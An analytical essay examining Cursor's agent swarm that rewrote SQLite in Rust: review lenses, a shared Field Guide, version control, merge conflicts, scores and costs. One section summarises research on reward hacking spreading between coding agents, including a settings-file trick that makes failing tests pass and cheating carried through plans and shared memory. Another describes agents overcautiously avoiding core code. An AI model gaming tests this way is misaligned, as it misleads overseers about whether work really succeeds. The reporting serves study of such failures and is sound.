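Now suppose that 300 of the mistakes come from a misleading passage in the manual that every reviewer believes. Each reviewer catches six in seven of the other 700, so each one alone still catches 600 of the 1,000. All three together miss about two of the 700, plus all 300 that come from the manual. They catch just under 70% of the mistakes, and adding more reviewers of the same kind could not raise that above 70%.

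Shared blind spots of this kind do occur. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) had AI agents write the same missile-launch decision program many times, using different models and programming languages, then ran 48 of the programs on a million random inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. The researchers traced many of the shared failures to parts of the specification that were hard or ambiguous. Variety still helped a lot. When three programs voted on each answer, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131. These agents wrote code rather than reviewing it, but a reviewer that reads the same manual as the worker can misread it in the same way.

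*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested reviewers on 30 pieces of code, tutorials and scripts containing 150 planted errors. Claude Opus 4.6 had written all of them. Two fresh reviews by the same model found 64 errors between them. Replacing one of them with a review by GPT-5.4 raised the total to 85. If the two models' misses had been independent, they would have found about 96.

Song also compared which errors the reviewers found. Two sessions of the same model shared 52% to 62% of their findings, and two different models shared 37% to 46%. Changing what Opus could see left the overlap at about 60%. So a different model seems to add more variety than a different view of the work, which gives reason to doubt that Cursor's lenses were all equally useful. But two GPT-5.4 reviews did almost as well as the mixed pair, so GPT-5.4 may simply be the better reviewer. Song also couldn't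 check the records of the Opus reviews against the model's raw output.

In *Bigger Isn't Always Better*, Kumar, Bararia and Raj (2026) are more pessimistic about mixing models. They gave 150 code changes to five models and concluded that the models mostly found the same bugs. Part of their case is flawed, because in their figures the share of bugs found falls from 29% to 23% or less when they add a second model's findings to the first's, and adding findings can't lower that share. Their simpler count, which is more useful, shows that none of the five models found anything in 19 of the 150 changes.

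Their best model also did far better on changes of under ten lines than on changes of more than 150 lines. That would favour a swarm that hands out narrow tasks, which should produce small changes. But most of the small changes contained artificial bugs and the large ones came from real projects, so size wasn't the only difference.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models' errors are more alike when the models are individually accurate, come from the same developer or share a base architecture. Lin doesn't say which models reviewed the SQLite runs. If GPT-5.5 reviewed its own work in the run where it was both planner and worker, Cursor would have had little of the variety he recommends.

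Lin suspects that the stacked reviews contributed a lot to the quality of the runs, and says that reviewing costs much less than the work it checks. He doesn't report what share of bugs any lens or combination of lenses caught, or how many false alarms they raised. Cursor could get these numbers by planting known bugs in one of the finished databases and recording which bugs each reviewer finds.

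### The Field Guide

Reviews correct an agent's mistake after it is made, and the Field Guide is meant to keep the next agent from repeating it. The Field Guide is a folder. The agents decide what to add and remove, and the only rule is a limit on the number of lines. The harness puts the folder's index file, `index.md`, into every agent's context at the start.

An agent's work doesn't change the model, so whatever the agent learns is lost when it finishes unless it leaves a written record. Lin thinks surprises are the most valuable things to record. A model can already write a loop in Rust, so a note about that would waste space. A useful note might record that one of the project's tests fails unless the agent first deletes a temporary file (again an invented example).

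Every agent has to read the index, so a 2,000-token index would use two million tokens across 1,000 agents and take up some of the context that the tree is supposed to save. Because of the line limit, once the index is full, an agent has to remove or shorten a line before adding another. Lin had learned a similar lesson with the old swarm, whose agents were told to keep rewriting their scratchpad files instead of adding to the end.

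Workers can also help one another indirectly through the guide. Lin compares this to how ants and termites coordinate by changing their surroundings. He calls the results promising but gives no figures and doesn't report a run without the guide.

A shared record can spread bad habits as well as good ones. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) studied how reward hacking, or getting credit by fooling the test instead of solving the problem, passes between coding agents. They trained small models with tests that could be fooled, until the models learned to cheat. One model most often cheated by adding a settings file that made failing tests show up as passes. The researchers then gave some of these solutions as examples to agents that had no such training, and asked those agents to solve new problems.

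Cheating rates varied widely between models. After seeing ten examples, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated on 85% of the problems and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 77%. Claude Opus 5 cheated on 17%. GPT-5.5, which Cursor used in one of its graded runs, cheated on fewer than 1%. But when GPT-5.5 failed and could try again with the test's error messages, it cheated about a quarter of the time.

The agents could pick up cheating without seeing any code. When a cheating model wrote only the plan, every coding agent the researchers tested cheated on some problems at the first attempt, at rates from 0.2% to 16%. None did when the planner was honest. Cheating also spread through a shared memory where agents recorded their solutions and test results, which is the setup closest to the Field Guide. On hard problems, it could continue after the agent that started it had left, and in some chains of agents the comments defending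 the cheating became more persuasive as the chain went on.

Hu and colleagues created their cheating agents on purpose and studied only three tricks in Python, so these rates don't predict what happens in an ordinary swarm. Cursor's agents also couldn't tamper with sqllogictest, since they didn't know about it. But they did have their own tests, and a planner told that every test has passed may move on. An honest mistake in the Field Guide could spread the same way, because every new agent starts by reading it.

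In these experiments, separate checking agents blocked most of the cheating solutions, although even the strictest rejected some genuine ones. Most of these agents let more cheating through when the researchers told them the code had passed its tests. This gives some support to Lin's idea of reviewers that see only part of the record.

Hu and colleagues recommend treating code, plans and memory entries from other agents as untrusted. Cursor could apply this to the Field Guide by requiring each entry to cite a manual page or a test that another agent can check. It could also plant a false entry in the guide at the start of a run and measure how long it stays there and how many agents act on it.

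## Preventing agents from overwriting and duplicating each other's work

Reviewers and the Field Guide deal with mistakes an agent makes on its own, but agents in a swarm can also damage each other's good work. One agent may overwrite a change another has just finished, or two may build the same component in incompatible ways. In the old swarm's SQLite run with Grok 4.5, merge conflicts were about as common as commits. For the new swarm, Cursor built its own version control system and developed fixes for five recurring failures.

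### Why Git and Cargo hold a swarm back

Git is the version control system most programmers use, and Cargo is the standard tool for building Rust programs. Both rely on locks, as did the shared task file in Lin's first swarm. A coarse lock covers far more than the process holding it needs, so other processes have to wait even when they need something different.

One of Git's locks protects the index, a file that lists what will go into the next commit. To update the index, Git writes the new contents to a file called `index.lock`, then renames that file to replace the old index. According to Git's documentation, a second process that tries to update the index before the rename fails because the lock file already exists. A programmer working alone rarely notices this, but in the browser project, Lin found that agents got in one another's way because many were running `git restore`, which brings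 back an earlier version of a file, at the same time.

The workers had separate copies of the code, but they still had to send, or "push", their commits to one shared branch, the line of commits that every agent builds on. As Martí explains in *Git at any scale*, Git locks the branch, checks that it still points to the expected commit, and only then moves it forward. If another agent has pushed first, the check fails, and the late agent has to fetch the new commits, combine its work with them and try again. By then the branch may have moved once more. As the programmer Mitchell Hashimoto put it, "Every time you push it's rejected" (quoted in Danjou, *Merge Queues Were Built for Humans. Agents Don't Wait*).

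Adding agents doesn't raise the maximum rate at which the branch can accept pushes. A push can succeed only if the agent fetched after the previous successful push, so successful pushes must be at least as far apart as the time it takes an agent to fetch, combine and push. If that takes five seconds, the branch can accept at most 720 pushes an hour. Five seconds is a guess, but the resulting limit is in the same range as the browser swarm's peak on Git, about 1,000 commits an hour.

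Cargo has a similar problem. It keeps compiled code in a build directory so it doesn't have to recompile unchanged parts, and by default one build locks the whole directory. Programmers run into this when their editor checks the code while they try to run it. The second command waits and shows the message "Blocking waiting for file lock on build directory", as in the forum question *Use cargo check in its own directory avoiding blocking cargo run*.

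Cargo's developers have been working on finer locks. *Implement fine grain locking for build-dir* (ranger-ross, 2025) gives each unit of a build its own lock, so two builds wait for each other only when they need the same unit. Each lock is a file, so large projects can exceed the limit on open files. The code editor Zed has over 1,500 units, while many Linux systems let a program open only 1,024 files by default. According to Rust Blog's *This Development-cycle in Cargo* (2026), two builds can also end up waiting for each other forever when they switch between kinds of lock. The Cargo team merged a minimal version in December 2025, but Rust's *Unstable Features* still lists it as experimental.

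Agents can avoid Cargo's lock if each has its own build directory, but then hundreds of agents compile and store nearly identical code. In the browser project, simultaneous builds read and wrote many gigabytes per second, and Lin found that the disk had become the bottleneck. A later browser run split the program into many self-contained crates. Its agents spent far less time waiting for the compiler and did several times as much work.

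### What is known about Cursor's version control system

Lin says the new version control system peaks at around 1,000 commits per second. Speed wasn't the only reason he gives for building it. Every change passes through version control, so collisions show up there first, and Cursor built several of its remedies directly into the system. Lin doesn't say which ones, but they probably include the agent that settles merge conflicts and the temporary block on files that have grown too large, since both have to act just as a commit arrives.

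Lin also leaves out how the system stores code and what replaces Git's locks. His February post suggested two ideas that the system may use. One was to borrow methods from databases, which let many users change different records at once. The other was copy-on-write storage, in which all agents share one stored copy of a file until one of them changes it. If 300 agents each changed five files in a project of 1,000, giving every agent a full copy would mean storing 300,000 files, while copy-on-write would need 2,500.

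Cursor's later post on version control, *Git at any scale*, doesn't fill these gaps. Plushcap's index dates it to 18 August and lists no later title on the swarm's version control up to the end of October. In the post, Martí describes Continuity, the storage behind Origin, Cursor's hosting service for ordinary Git repositories. He never mentions the swarm's system, so Continuity's design and figures aren't evidence of how that system works.

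Continuity gives a sense of how fast a host can make Git. Most of a push is new files and commits, and a small part moves the branch. Continuity saves the files and commits to cloud storage first, so only the branch update has to wait for other pushes. This lets a repository accept up to 120 pushes per second, or more than 300 with faster storage. That is well short of 1,000 commits per second, but the figures aren't directly comparable because one push can carry several commits.

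Other companies have had trouble with Git too. GitLab's *Scaling Git for the agentic software factory* (2026) says that Anthropic's merges into its main codebase rose from about 2,500 a day in May 2026 to over 30,000 in September, and that its engineers built their own system, Scion. GitLab has a reason to emphasise the problem because it sells a product for it. Even 30,000 merges a day is only about one every three seconds, but Anthropic's codebase is enormous, and GitLab says that starting a single agent on a large codebase can require transferring 5 to 10 gigabytes. A Rust database of a few thousand or tens of thousands of lines wouldn't have that problem.

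*Building fine-grained version control for agents with Rust and Durable Objects* (Scandurra, 2026) describes a different approach. DeltaDB, from the founders of Zed, sends out every edit as a person or agent makes it and merges the edits continuously. This should reveal collisions earlier than waiting for each agent to finish. Neither DeltaDB nor a faster version of Git would help two planners who want different designs.

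### Two planners design the same thing

Lin calls this failure split-brain design. Two planners don't know about each other, and each has its own version of the same concept built in a different part of the code.

When a swarm builds a database, the agent planning query results and the agent planning indexes both need a function that decides which of two values comes first. Suppose one planner has a worker write a function that puts NULL first, and the other has a worker write one that puts NULL last. Each function passes its own tests, and there is no merge conflict because the functions are in different files. But a query that reads rows in index order returns them in a different order from one that sorts them itself. The visible sign of this problem is duplication, such as the three separate packages for SQL that the swarm created in the old Grok 4.5 run.

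Cursor addressed this in the planners' instructions. A planner makes design decisions itself and also has to make sure that no two branches it delegates will decide the same question. In the example, only the root planner is above both the query planner and the index planner, so it would have to decide how values compare before either starts.

### Planners fight over the same files

Planners can also clash when they know about each other. One changes a shared file to suit its plan, the other changes it back, and the history fills up with reversals. Merge tools can't resolve this, because the planners disagree about what the program should do.

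Cursor has agents record their decisions in shared design documents. Code that depends on a decision carries a reference to the document, and the compiler checks the reference. If two planners have unknowingly recorded contradictory decisions, an agent called the reconciler merges the documents. Lin doesn't show what a reference looks like, but in Rust it could be as simple as this invented one:

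```rust
// design.rs: decisions that all planners share

/// NULL sorts before every other value,
/// in query results and in indexes.
pub struct NullsSortFirst;

// sort.rs: part of the executor

use design::NullsSortFirst;
const _: NullsSortFirst = NullsSortFirst;
```

The first file is the design document, which explains the decision and names it. The last line of the second file does nothing when the program runs. It only makes the compiler look up the name `NullsSortFirst`, so the build fails if that name no longer exists.

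Suppose the planner for indexes has recorded the opposite decision as `NullsSortLast`, and the index code refers to that name. The reconciler compares the two entries with the manual, finds that SQLite puts NULL first, and deletes `NullsSortLast`. The next time an agent builds the index code, compilation fails because the name no longer exists. The agent then reads the remaining decision in the design document and changes how the index sorts to match.

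A reference like this can identify code that needs attention, but not whether an agent has repaired it properly. An agent could change the name in the reference without fixing the sorting code, and the program would build with the index still wrong. If the reconciler rewrote the explanation but kept the name, the compiler would report nothing. Cursor's own references may be stricter, but a reviewer or a test would still have to check that the code does what the document describes.

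### Workers run into merge conflicts

Workers constantly change the same files. To settle a conflict, a worker has to stop, find out what the other agent was doing and write a version that serves both. According to Lin, workers instead either overwrite the other agent's change or abandon their own.

Suppose a file ends with a list of the database's built-in functions. One worker adds `upper` at the end while another adds `round` in the same place. The list should contain both, but the second worker's task is only about `round`, so it may keep its own version of the list and drop `upper`. The planner already has a handoff that lists `upper` as finished, and nobody may notice that it's missing until a query uses it.

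In the new swarm, a neutral agent with no task of its own to favour settles the conflict for both workers. But it has less information about each change than the worker that wrote it, and Lin gives no figures on how often it resolves conflicts correctly.

He compares this agent to a merge queue, which many engineering teams use. A simple queue takes one proposed change at a time, combines it with the latest code, runs the tests and accepts or rejects it. Danjou, who runs a company that sells merge queues, concedes that such a queue becomes a bottleneck when agents produce the changes. He would make the queue faster and let it handle changes in parallel, because it is the one place where a team can still control what enters the shared code. The old swarm's integrator was the same kind of bottleneck. The neutral agent steps in only when changes conflict, so other changes don't wait for it.

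The neutral agent can cope only if conflicts are fairly rare. The old Grok 4.5 run averaged nearly 600 conflicts a minute. If each took an agent one minute to settle, almost 600 agents would have been needed full-time. The new run averaged about four a minute at most, which four agents could handle at the same speed. Something other than the neutral agent must therefore have kept the number of conflicts down.

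In February, Lin still thought it better to tolerate some "turbulence" when agents changed the same file, because in his experience with the browser, the code soon settled. In the old Grok 4.5 run, however, the conflicts never settled.

### Files grow too large

Far more agents work on some files than on others. Each agent adds a little code, and none has the job of keeping the file small, so it grows into what Lin calls a megafile. Megafiles are slow to copy, compare and merge, and agents' edits to them constantly conflict. In the old Grok 4.5 run, the largest files grew from start to finish. The worst one had 7,771 conflicts, about 11% of the run's total, and 1,173 different agents worked on it.

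Splitting a file can greatly reduce the number of possible conflicts between agents. If ten agents are editing one file, 45 pairs of agents could conflict, but if the same code is split into five files with two agents in each, only five pairs could. This is a rough guide, since agents in the same file don't always edit the same lines, but it shows why conflicts are concentrated in the files that the most agents edit.

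Cursor gave workers a way to flag a bloated file. The system then blocks new commits while an outside agent splits the file into smaller modules. The block is itself a coarse lock, and agents with unfinished changes to the old file presumably have to fit them into the new ones. This disruption is reasonable if it happens a few times early in a run, but less so if the same code needs splitting again every half hour. Lin doesn't say how often workers flagged a file or how long the blocks lasted. In the new run, the most contested file had 47 conflicts.

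### Agents avoid changing core code

The last failure, which Lin calls ossification, comes from excessive caution. Lin thinks models have learned from working with people on existing codebases not to touch core code, even when it needs to change. That habit is sensible in a bank's payment system, but in a database that is three hours old it leaves early mistakes in place, and later agents have to work around them.

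For example, SQLite by default treats 'Woolf' and 'woolf' as different, but a column declared with `COLLATE NOCASE` ignores case. Suppose a worker has to add this feature, but the program's central comparison function can't accept such a rule. A cautious worker would write a second function and use it only in its own part of the code. The index would still use the original function, so a search through the index for 'woolf' would miss the rows for 'Woolf'.

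Cursor's remedy is to allow agents to break things on purpose. An agent that thinks a core change is worthwhile can make a small, focused patch outside its own task and leave a comment that explains it. Here the worker could change the function like this:

```rust
// Before
fn compare(a: &Value, b: &Value) -> Ordering

// After
// Changed on purpose: a column can now choose how to compare text.
// Pass the column's own rule, or Rule::Exact if it has none.
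fn compare(a: &Value, b: &Value, rule: Rule) -> Ordering
```

Sorting, indexes and the `MAX` function all call `compare` with two values, so none of those calls compiles once the patch is in the shared code. The compiler gives the file and line of each call and reports that the function takes three arguments, not two. The agent working on indexes follows the error to the function, reads the comment and passes the rule for the indexed column. The agent working on `MAX` passes the rule for the column whose largest value `MAX` returns. The agent that made the patch didn't need to know that either piece of code existed.

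The comment matters because many agents may hit the same error at once. In the browser project, Lin found that when every commit had to be free of errors, workers left their own tasks to fix the same mistake and interfered with one another's repairs. Each agent can learn from the comment what to do in its own code, so it has less reason to undo the patch or attempt a general fix.

This works only if the change affects something the compiler checks. Suppose the worker had kept the two arguments and made `compare` ignore capitalization everywhere. All the old calls would still compile, so no agent would see an error, and every column that needed exact comparison would return wrong answers.

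### How much changed in the Grok 4.5 runs

Lin's most detailed collision figures are for the two runs in which Grok 4.5 did both the planning and the coding. The numbers marked "estimate" below are based on his statement that the old run committed at roughly 70 times the new run's pace, and on the assumption that the new run kept that pace for all four hours.

| | Old swarm | New swarm |
|---|---|---|
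| Time covered | about 2 hours | 4 hours |
| Commits | 68,000 | about 1,900 (estimate) |
| Average commits per second | about 9 | about 0.13 (estimate) |
| Merge conflicts | over 70,000 | under 1,000 |
| Conflicts per commit | about 1 | at most about 0.5 (estimate) |
| Conflicts in the worst file | 7,771 | 47 |
| Crates | 54 | 9 |

Most of the drop from 70,000 conflicts to under 1,000 comes from the new swarm making fewer commits. At the earlier rate of about one conflict per commit, the new run's 1,900 commits would have produced about 1,900 conflicts. Fewer conflicts per commit account for the rest of the drop. A commit in the new run may still have had close to an even chance of causing a conflict, or a much lower one, since "fewer than a thousand" is only an upper limit.

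The remedies may still have helped. When two planners keep reversing each other's changes, each reversal adds a commit, as does each failed repair of a bad merge. Lin thinks most of the old run's 68,000 commits were busywork of this kind. If he is right, the remedies reduced the number of commits by preventing that busywork. But the new swarm's workers may also have put more work into each commit, which would lower the count without any improvement in coordination. Lin doesn't report the size of the commits or how many of them undid earlier ones. Cursor could work out both from the two runs' commit histories, which would largely settle whether better coordination or larger commits lowered the count.

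Conflict counts also miss collisions that leave no overlapping text. *AI agent collisions* (Hall, 2026) gives the example of one developer changing an interface while another writes code for the old version. The changes are in different files, so they merge without a conflict. Rust's compiler catches many of these cases, but it does not catch the two sorting functions that handle NULL differently.

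The old run produced 54 crates, while the new run settled on nine early and never added another. The old run's three SQL packages are better evidence of that kind of duplication than its crate total, because having many crates isn't a fault in itself. Splitting the browser into many crates had sped up its builds. Nobody outside Cursor can check either total against the published code, because minisqlite comes from a different run. *Cursor Rewrites SQLite* (2026) reports that minisqlite has 14 crates, but the article also mistakenly places the 70,000 conflicts in the browser project.

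The figure of 1,000 commits per second can't describe these runs either. At that speed, the old swarm would have made all 68,000 of its commits in 68 seconds, and the new one would have finished in about two. Lin doesn't say which job reached the peak. The new run averaged roughly 490 commits an hour, about half of what the browser swarm had managed on Git at its busiest, so its success can't have depended on sustaining a rate that Git couldn't handle. If the new version control system helped with SQLite, it was probably because of its built-in remedies.

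The old swarm averaged 34,000 commits an hour, 34 times the browser swarm's peak on Git. Lin doesn't say which version control system the old swarm used. Either Cursor had moved it to the new system for this comparison, or Git can handle far more commits than the browser project suggested. If the old and new swarms both ran on the new system, its speed can't explain why one did so much better than the other.

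## Comparing the old swarm's results with the new one's

The conflict counts cover only the two runs with Grok 4.5, but Cursor compared the two swarms' sqllogictest scores for all four model mixes. In two mixes, a single model, either GPT-5.5 or Grok 4.5, both planned and wrote the code. In the other two, Opus 4.8 or Fable 5 did the planning and Composer 2.5 wrote the code. Each comparison used the same models in both swarms, so stronger models can't explain the new swarm's better scores.

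### The scores at four hours

At the four-hour cutoff, the new runs scored between 73% and 85% and the old ones between 11% and 77%. According to Lin, the new swarm did better with every mix. It reached 80% with Grok 4.5, while Cursor had paused the old swarm's Grok run before two hours. With the Fable 5 hybrid, the new swarm passed about two-thirds of the suite within the first hour. Lin shows the other scores for individual mixes as curves and doesn't state them in the text.

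The improvement varied widely between mixes. In the mix where the old swarm scored 77%, the new one scored between 77% and 85%, a gain of at most eight points. In the mix where the old swarm scored 11%, the new one scored at least 73%, a gain of at least 62 points. Lin doesn't make clear whether the 11% is the last score of the paused Grok run. If it is, the lowest old score comes from a run that had less than half as much time as the others.

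A score at a fixed hour also depends on the order in which the agents build things. A swarm that spent its first three hours on B-trees, the file format and the journal, before writing a parser, would still score zero because its database couldn't answer any queries. Another swarm might start with a parser and simple tables in memory, reach 75% in the first hour, and then work on storage for several hours while its score barely moved. Both might finish after six hours, but the second would look far better after three.

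Lin reports that some runs scored low for hours and then rose sharply, while others scored early and then levelled off. He advises that "trends matter more than exact scores at exact moments". The new Fable hybrid seems to have scored early. It had about 67% after one hour and at most 85% after four, so it gained no more than about 18 points in the last three hours.

The time each run took to reach 95% would be a fairer measure, because a swarm has to build nearly everything the suite tests to get that far. Lin doesn't give those times, or the time any run took to reach 100%.

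### The final grades

Cursor let runs continue after the four-hour cutoff, and all four of the new swarm's databases eventually passed the whole suite. The old swarm's Fable hybrid also passed, and its Opus hybrid reached 97%. The table gives the final results Lin states in his text.

| Planner and worker | Old swarm's grade | New swarm's grade | Old swarm's engine lines | New swarm's engine lines |
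|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 in both roles | not stated | 100% | not stated | not stated |
| Grok 4.5 in both roles | paused before two hours | 100% | not stated | not stated |
| Opus 4.8 and Composer 2.5 | 97% | 100% | 19,013 | 4,645 |
| Fable 5 and Composer 2.5 | 100% | 100% | 64,305 | 9,908 |

With Fable 5 planning, the old swarm could also build a database that answered every test query, so the final grade alone doesn't distinguish the two systems.

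The old Opus run scored 97%, and the missing 3% is hard to interpret. If Cursor used all 7.2 million queries, the run got 216,000 of them wrong, which could be due to one missing feature or many small faults. Lin doesn't say whether the run stopped improving at 97% or Cursor ended it there.

The comparison also depends on how long the runs lasted. The new harness made a large practical difference if the old Fable hybrid needed 30 hours to reach 100% and the new one needed six, but very little if the old one needed only seven.

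### What the line counts could mean

The old swarm's Fable hybrid had 64,305 lines of engine code, about six and a half times the new swarm's 9,908. The old swarm's Opus hybrid had about four times as many lines as the new swarm's, even though its database received a lower grade. Lin presents these figures as a sign that better coordination produced a cleaner codebase.

That is plausible, because split-brain design leaves a program with several versions of the same code and extra code to convert between them. Fixes are also simpler when an agent has only one function to correct.

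But a program can also be shorter because it does less. Sqllogictest doesn't test transactions, so an engine with no journal could pass every query while leaving out a difficult part of SQLite. If the old swarm had built the journal and the new one hadn't, the new engine would have the same grade and fewer lines but be the worse database. Lin says Cursor's reviewers confirmed that the agents had built the system evenly, which is some evidence against this, but he doesn't say how complete any of the four hybrid databases was.

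The sizes are surprisingly small. The new Opus engine has 4,645 lines of Rust, fewer than six for each page of the manual. Some pages cover things that need little or no engine code, such as how SQLite's developers test it. Even so, Kyars's six agents wrote about 19,000 lines, and their engine still had no subqueries or `CASE`.

One possible explanation is that Lin's count leaves out much of the program. He doesn't define "engine code", which could mean everything except the tests, or only the parts that plan and execute queries, without the parser and the storage code. *Cursor Rewrites SQLite* gives a size of about 200,000 lines of Rust for minisqlite, which came from a run with Opus 4.8 in both roles. That is 43 times the size of the Opus hybrid's engine. A difference that large suggests that the two figures count different things, though the change of worker model may explain part of it.

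Published line counts vary even for SQLite itself. Its developers put the library at about 156,000 lines of C, excluding blank lines and comments, while Yang and colleagues list it at about 75,000 in ProgramBench. If Lin counted both swarms' code in the same way, his comparison is still informative, though the ratio would mean more than the absolute numbers.

Unequal running times could distort that ratio. The hybrid runs continued past four hours, and a swarm tends to add code for as long as it works. If the old Fable run lasted much longer, some of its extra lines may come from the extra time. Code length also varies with the planner. The new swarm's Fable-planned engine was more than twice as long as its Opus-planned one, although both used the same harness and worker model and received the same grade.

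A larger codebase isn't necessarily more complete either. Vagabond Research's *Your LLM Doesn't Write Correct Code. It Writes Plausible Code* examined a different AI-written version of SQLite in Rust, which has 576,000 lines and passes its own tests. But in a test with 100 rows, it took about 20,000 times as long as SQLite to look up rows by their primary key. The slowdown came from how the engine found rows.

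Cursor could find out what the extra lines do by running sqllogictest on each finished database and recording which lines execute. Yang and colleagues' agents used this measurement, called line coverage, to find parts of a program that their tests had missed. Suppose the queries used 90% of the new Fable engine but only 15% of the old one. The unused 85% would be either abandoned code or features the suite doesn't test. An engineer could then try those features directly. If the old database could recover from a crash and the new one couldn't, the extra code would have added something useful. Only Cursor can do this for now, because it hasn't published any of the four hybrid codebases.

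### Cursor's argument from behaviour

Lin says the comparison that matters is between the harnesses, and that they differed far more in behaviour than in score. This is a reasonable reply to the complaint about final grades, because once two databases both reach 100%, the grade can't show that one swarm worked in an orderly way while the other repeatedly undid its own work.

The two Grok runs differed at least seventyfold in merge conflicts, which is unlikely to be luck. But the figures for commits, conflicts and crates all come from the Grok runs, where the old swarm failed most visibly. Lin gives only engine line counts for the hybrids, and his text has no behavioural figures for GPT-5.5. The old Fable hybrid finished the job, so its conflicts can't have been as destructive as those in the old Grok run. Publishing its conflict history would show whether the old harness struggled with every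 model or mainly with Grok 4.5.

How the agents behave during a run also matters mainly for its effects. Fewer conflicts should save time and money and make the code easier to maintain, but Cursor has to measure those effects separately.

### How much one run can show

Cursor appears to have run each swarm once with each mix. Agents' behavior varies between runs even with identical settings, so some of the difference between two runs is due to chance.

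Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, measured how large that chance element can be. They asked coding agents to improve a program that predicts whether a flight will leave late, and ran each of six pairings of agent software and model 52 times with fixed settings. The typical spread between identical runs was larger than the difference between the best and worst pairings' averages. When they compared pairings using only three runs of each, the weaker pairing came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. They estimated that ranking the agents reliably would take roughly 39 to 113 runs of each.

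Averaging over many tasks reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 attempts at tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs. A system's overall score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they counted. Cursor couldn't average over tasks because it had only one.

The agents in these studies worked alone. A swarm has hundreds of workers, and their good and bad luck may partly cancel out. But an early decision by the root planner affects every agent below it, so a single unlucky choice could spoil a whole run.

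Chance could easily explain the smallest gap in Cursor's results, the new swarm's gain of at most eight points over the old one's 77%. Lyu and colleagues found that two identical runs on the same ProgramBench task differed by about seven points on average. A gain of 62 points or more is much harder to explain by chance.

The new swarm also won all four comparisons. If the two harnesses were equally good, each comparison would be a coin toss, and the new swarm would win all four one time in 16. Its four wins are fairly good evidence that the new harness is better, and the size of the largest gap strengthens that evidence. They are weak evidence of how much better the harness is with any particular mix.

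All of this assumes that Cursor published every run. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends repeated independent runs before declaring a difference, and cautions against choosing the best run after seeing the results. Lin doesn't say whether Cursor discarded or restarted any runs in the four mixes. He does say that Cursor dropped GPT-5.6 Sol because it had no time to adjust its prompts for the new model, and he thought that adjusting them for one model alone would make the comparison inaccurate. That is a fair reason, but the new swarm's perfect record therefore excludes a model that had given it serious trouble.

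Cursor developed the old swarm in early 2026, before any of the five models in the experiment came out. If prompts need adjusting for each new model, the old swarm may have done badly partly because its prompts suited older models. Lin doesn't say whether Cursor updated the prompts.

### Runs that would isolate each change

The new harness differs from the old one in at least eight ways: the version control system, the remedies for the five kinds of collision, the review lenses and the Field Guide. Cursor tested them all together, so we can't tell from its results which ones helped. Some might do nothing or make things slightly worse.

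The easiest useful test would be to give the old swarm the new swarm's prompts and change nothing else. Two of the changes, the rule that planners make design decisions themselves and the permission to break core code, may need little more than new instructions. If the old swarm then did nearly as well as the new one, other developers could get much of the benefit without building a version control system.

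Cursor could then remove one change at a time from the new swarm. Every new run ended at 100%, so the final grade would drop only if a removal had a severe effect. The hours and tokens needed to reach 95% would be more sensitive measures.

Lyu and colleagues' result gives a rough idea of how many repeats Cursor would need. If identical SQLite runs also differ by seven points on average, their standard deviation, a common measure of spread, is about six points. A standard formula for the number of runs of each version is

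n ≈ 16σ² / d²

where σ is the standard deviation and d is the difference to detect. This gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size. Detecting a ten-point difference in the four-hour score would take about six runs of each version, and a five-point difference about 25. Six runs each of the full swarm and eight reduced versions would make 54 runs. At the price of the cheapest graded run, they would cost about $72,000.

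A cheaper design would switch several changes on and off at once. Cursor could choose 16 combinations so that each change is present in eight runs and absent in the other eight, with the other changes balanced between the two groups. It could then estimate all eight effects from those 16 runs, for about $21,000. The estimates would be harder to interpret if the changes depend strongly on one another, as some probably do.

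For example, the neutral merge agent can keep up with conflicts only if something else limits their number. Its measured effect could therefore differ between adding it to the old swarm and removing it from the new one, so Cursor would need to run both tests.

Researchers have already done this kind of work on single agents. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka describe a 2026 study in which Lewis changed only how a harness managed an agent's context. With the same model and the same 169 repair tasks, complete solutions rose from 43 to 72, and the improvement carried over to three other models. They also describe how Fan and colleagues removed components of one harness and tested four models. Planning made the weaker models more accurate, but for the stronger ones it mainly saved money. Cursor should therefore repeat its removals with at least two model mixes, since one mix may need a component that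 another doesn't.

Finally, both complete harnesses should build a project that Cursor's engineers didn't use while developing the new one, such as an interpreter for a small programming language. A similar lead for the new harness would show that its improvements aren't specific to databases.

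## Choosing the models and counting the cost

Every graded mix of models reached 100% on the new swarm, but the most expensive one cost about eight times as much as the cheapest. Lin quotes the totals for those two mixes, and The Decoder lists all six totals from his cost chart.

| Planner and worker | Total cost | Multiple of the cheapest | Grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 and Composer 2.5 | $1,339 | 1.0 | full |
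| Grok 4.5 in both roles | $1,928 | 1.4 | full |
| Fable 5 and Composer 2.5 | $2,234 | 1.7 | full |
| Opus 4.8 in both roles | $5,153 | 3.8 | informal only |
| GPT-5.5 in both roles | $10,565 | 7.9 | full |
| Fable 5 in both roles | $20,057 | 15.0 | informal only |

Cursor added the two informally graded runs to estimate what an expensive model costs when it does all the work. Lin would expect both to do well, but he draws no conclusions about their quality. The Opus 4.8 solo run, which produced minisqlite, cost almost four times as much as the cheapest run.

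Lin's text gives no cost for any run of the old swarm. The label on his cost chart mentions both swarms, but The Decoder's list has only one total for each mix of models. *Cursor Agent Swarms*, a commentary on the experiment, calls the old swarm more expensive but gives no figure. The old Grok run may have cost less than the new one, since Cursor paused it before it had run for two hours. So the reported savings come from comparing mixes of models, and nobody outside Cursor can say how much the new harness saved.

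The Decoder reports on a much larger project, in which 64 instances of a prerelease Fable 5 did most of the work of rewriting Bun, a program for running JavaScript, in Rust. They wrote over a million lines in 11 days for about $165,000. That is at most 17 cents a line, compared with 29 cents for the Opus hybrid's engine and 23 cents for the Fable hybrid's. However, Bun's agents had existing code to translate, and padding a program with extra code also lowers its cost per line.

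### What a token costs

Model makers charge more for output, the text a model writes, than for input, the text it reads. They charge much less for cached input, which is text the model has already processed, because they can reuse that processing and pass on part of the saving. Most of an agent's input can be cached, since the harness resends the whole conversation so far at each step of the agent's loop.

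| Price per million tokens | Input | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | $10.00 | $1.00 | $50.00 |
| GPT-5.5 | $5.00 | $0.50 | $30.00 |
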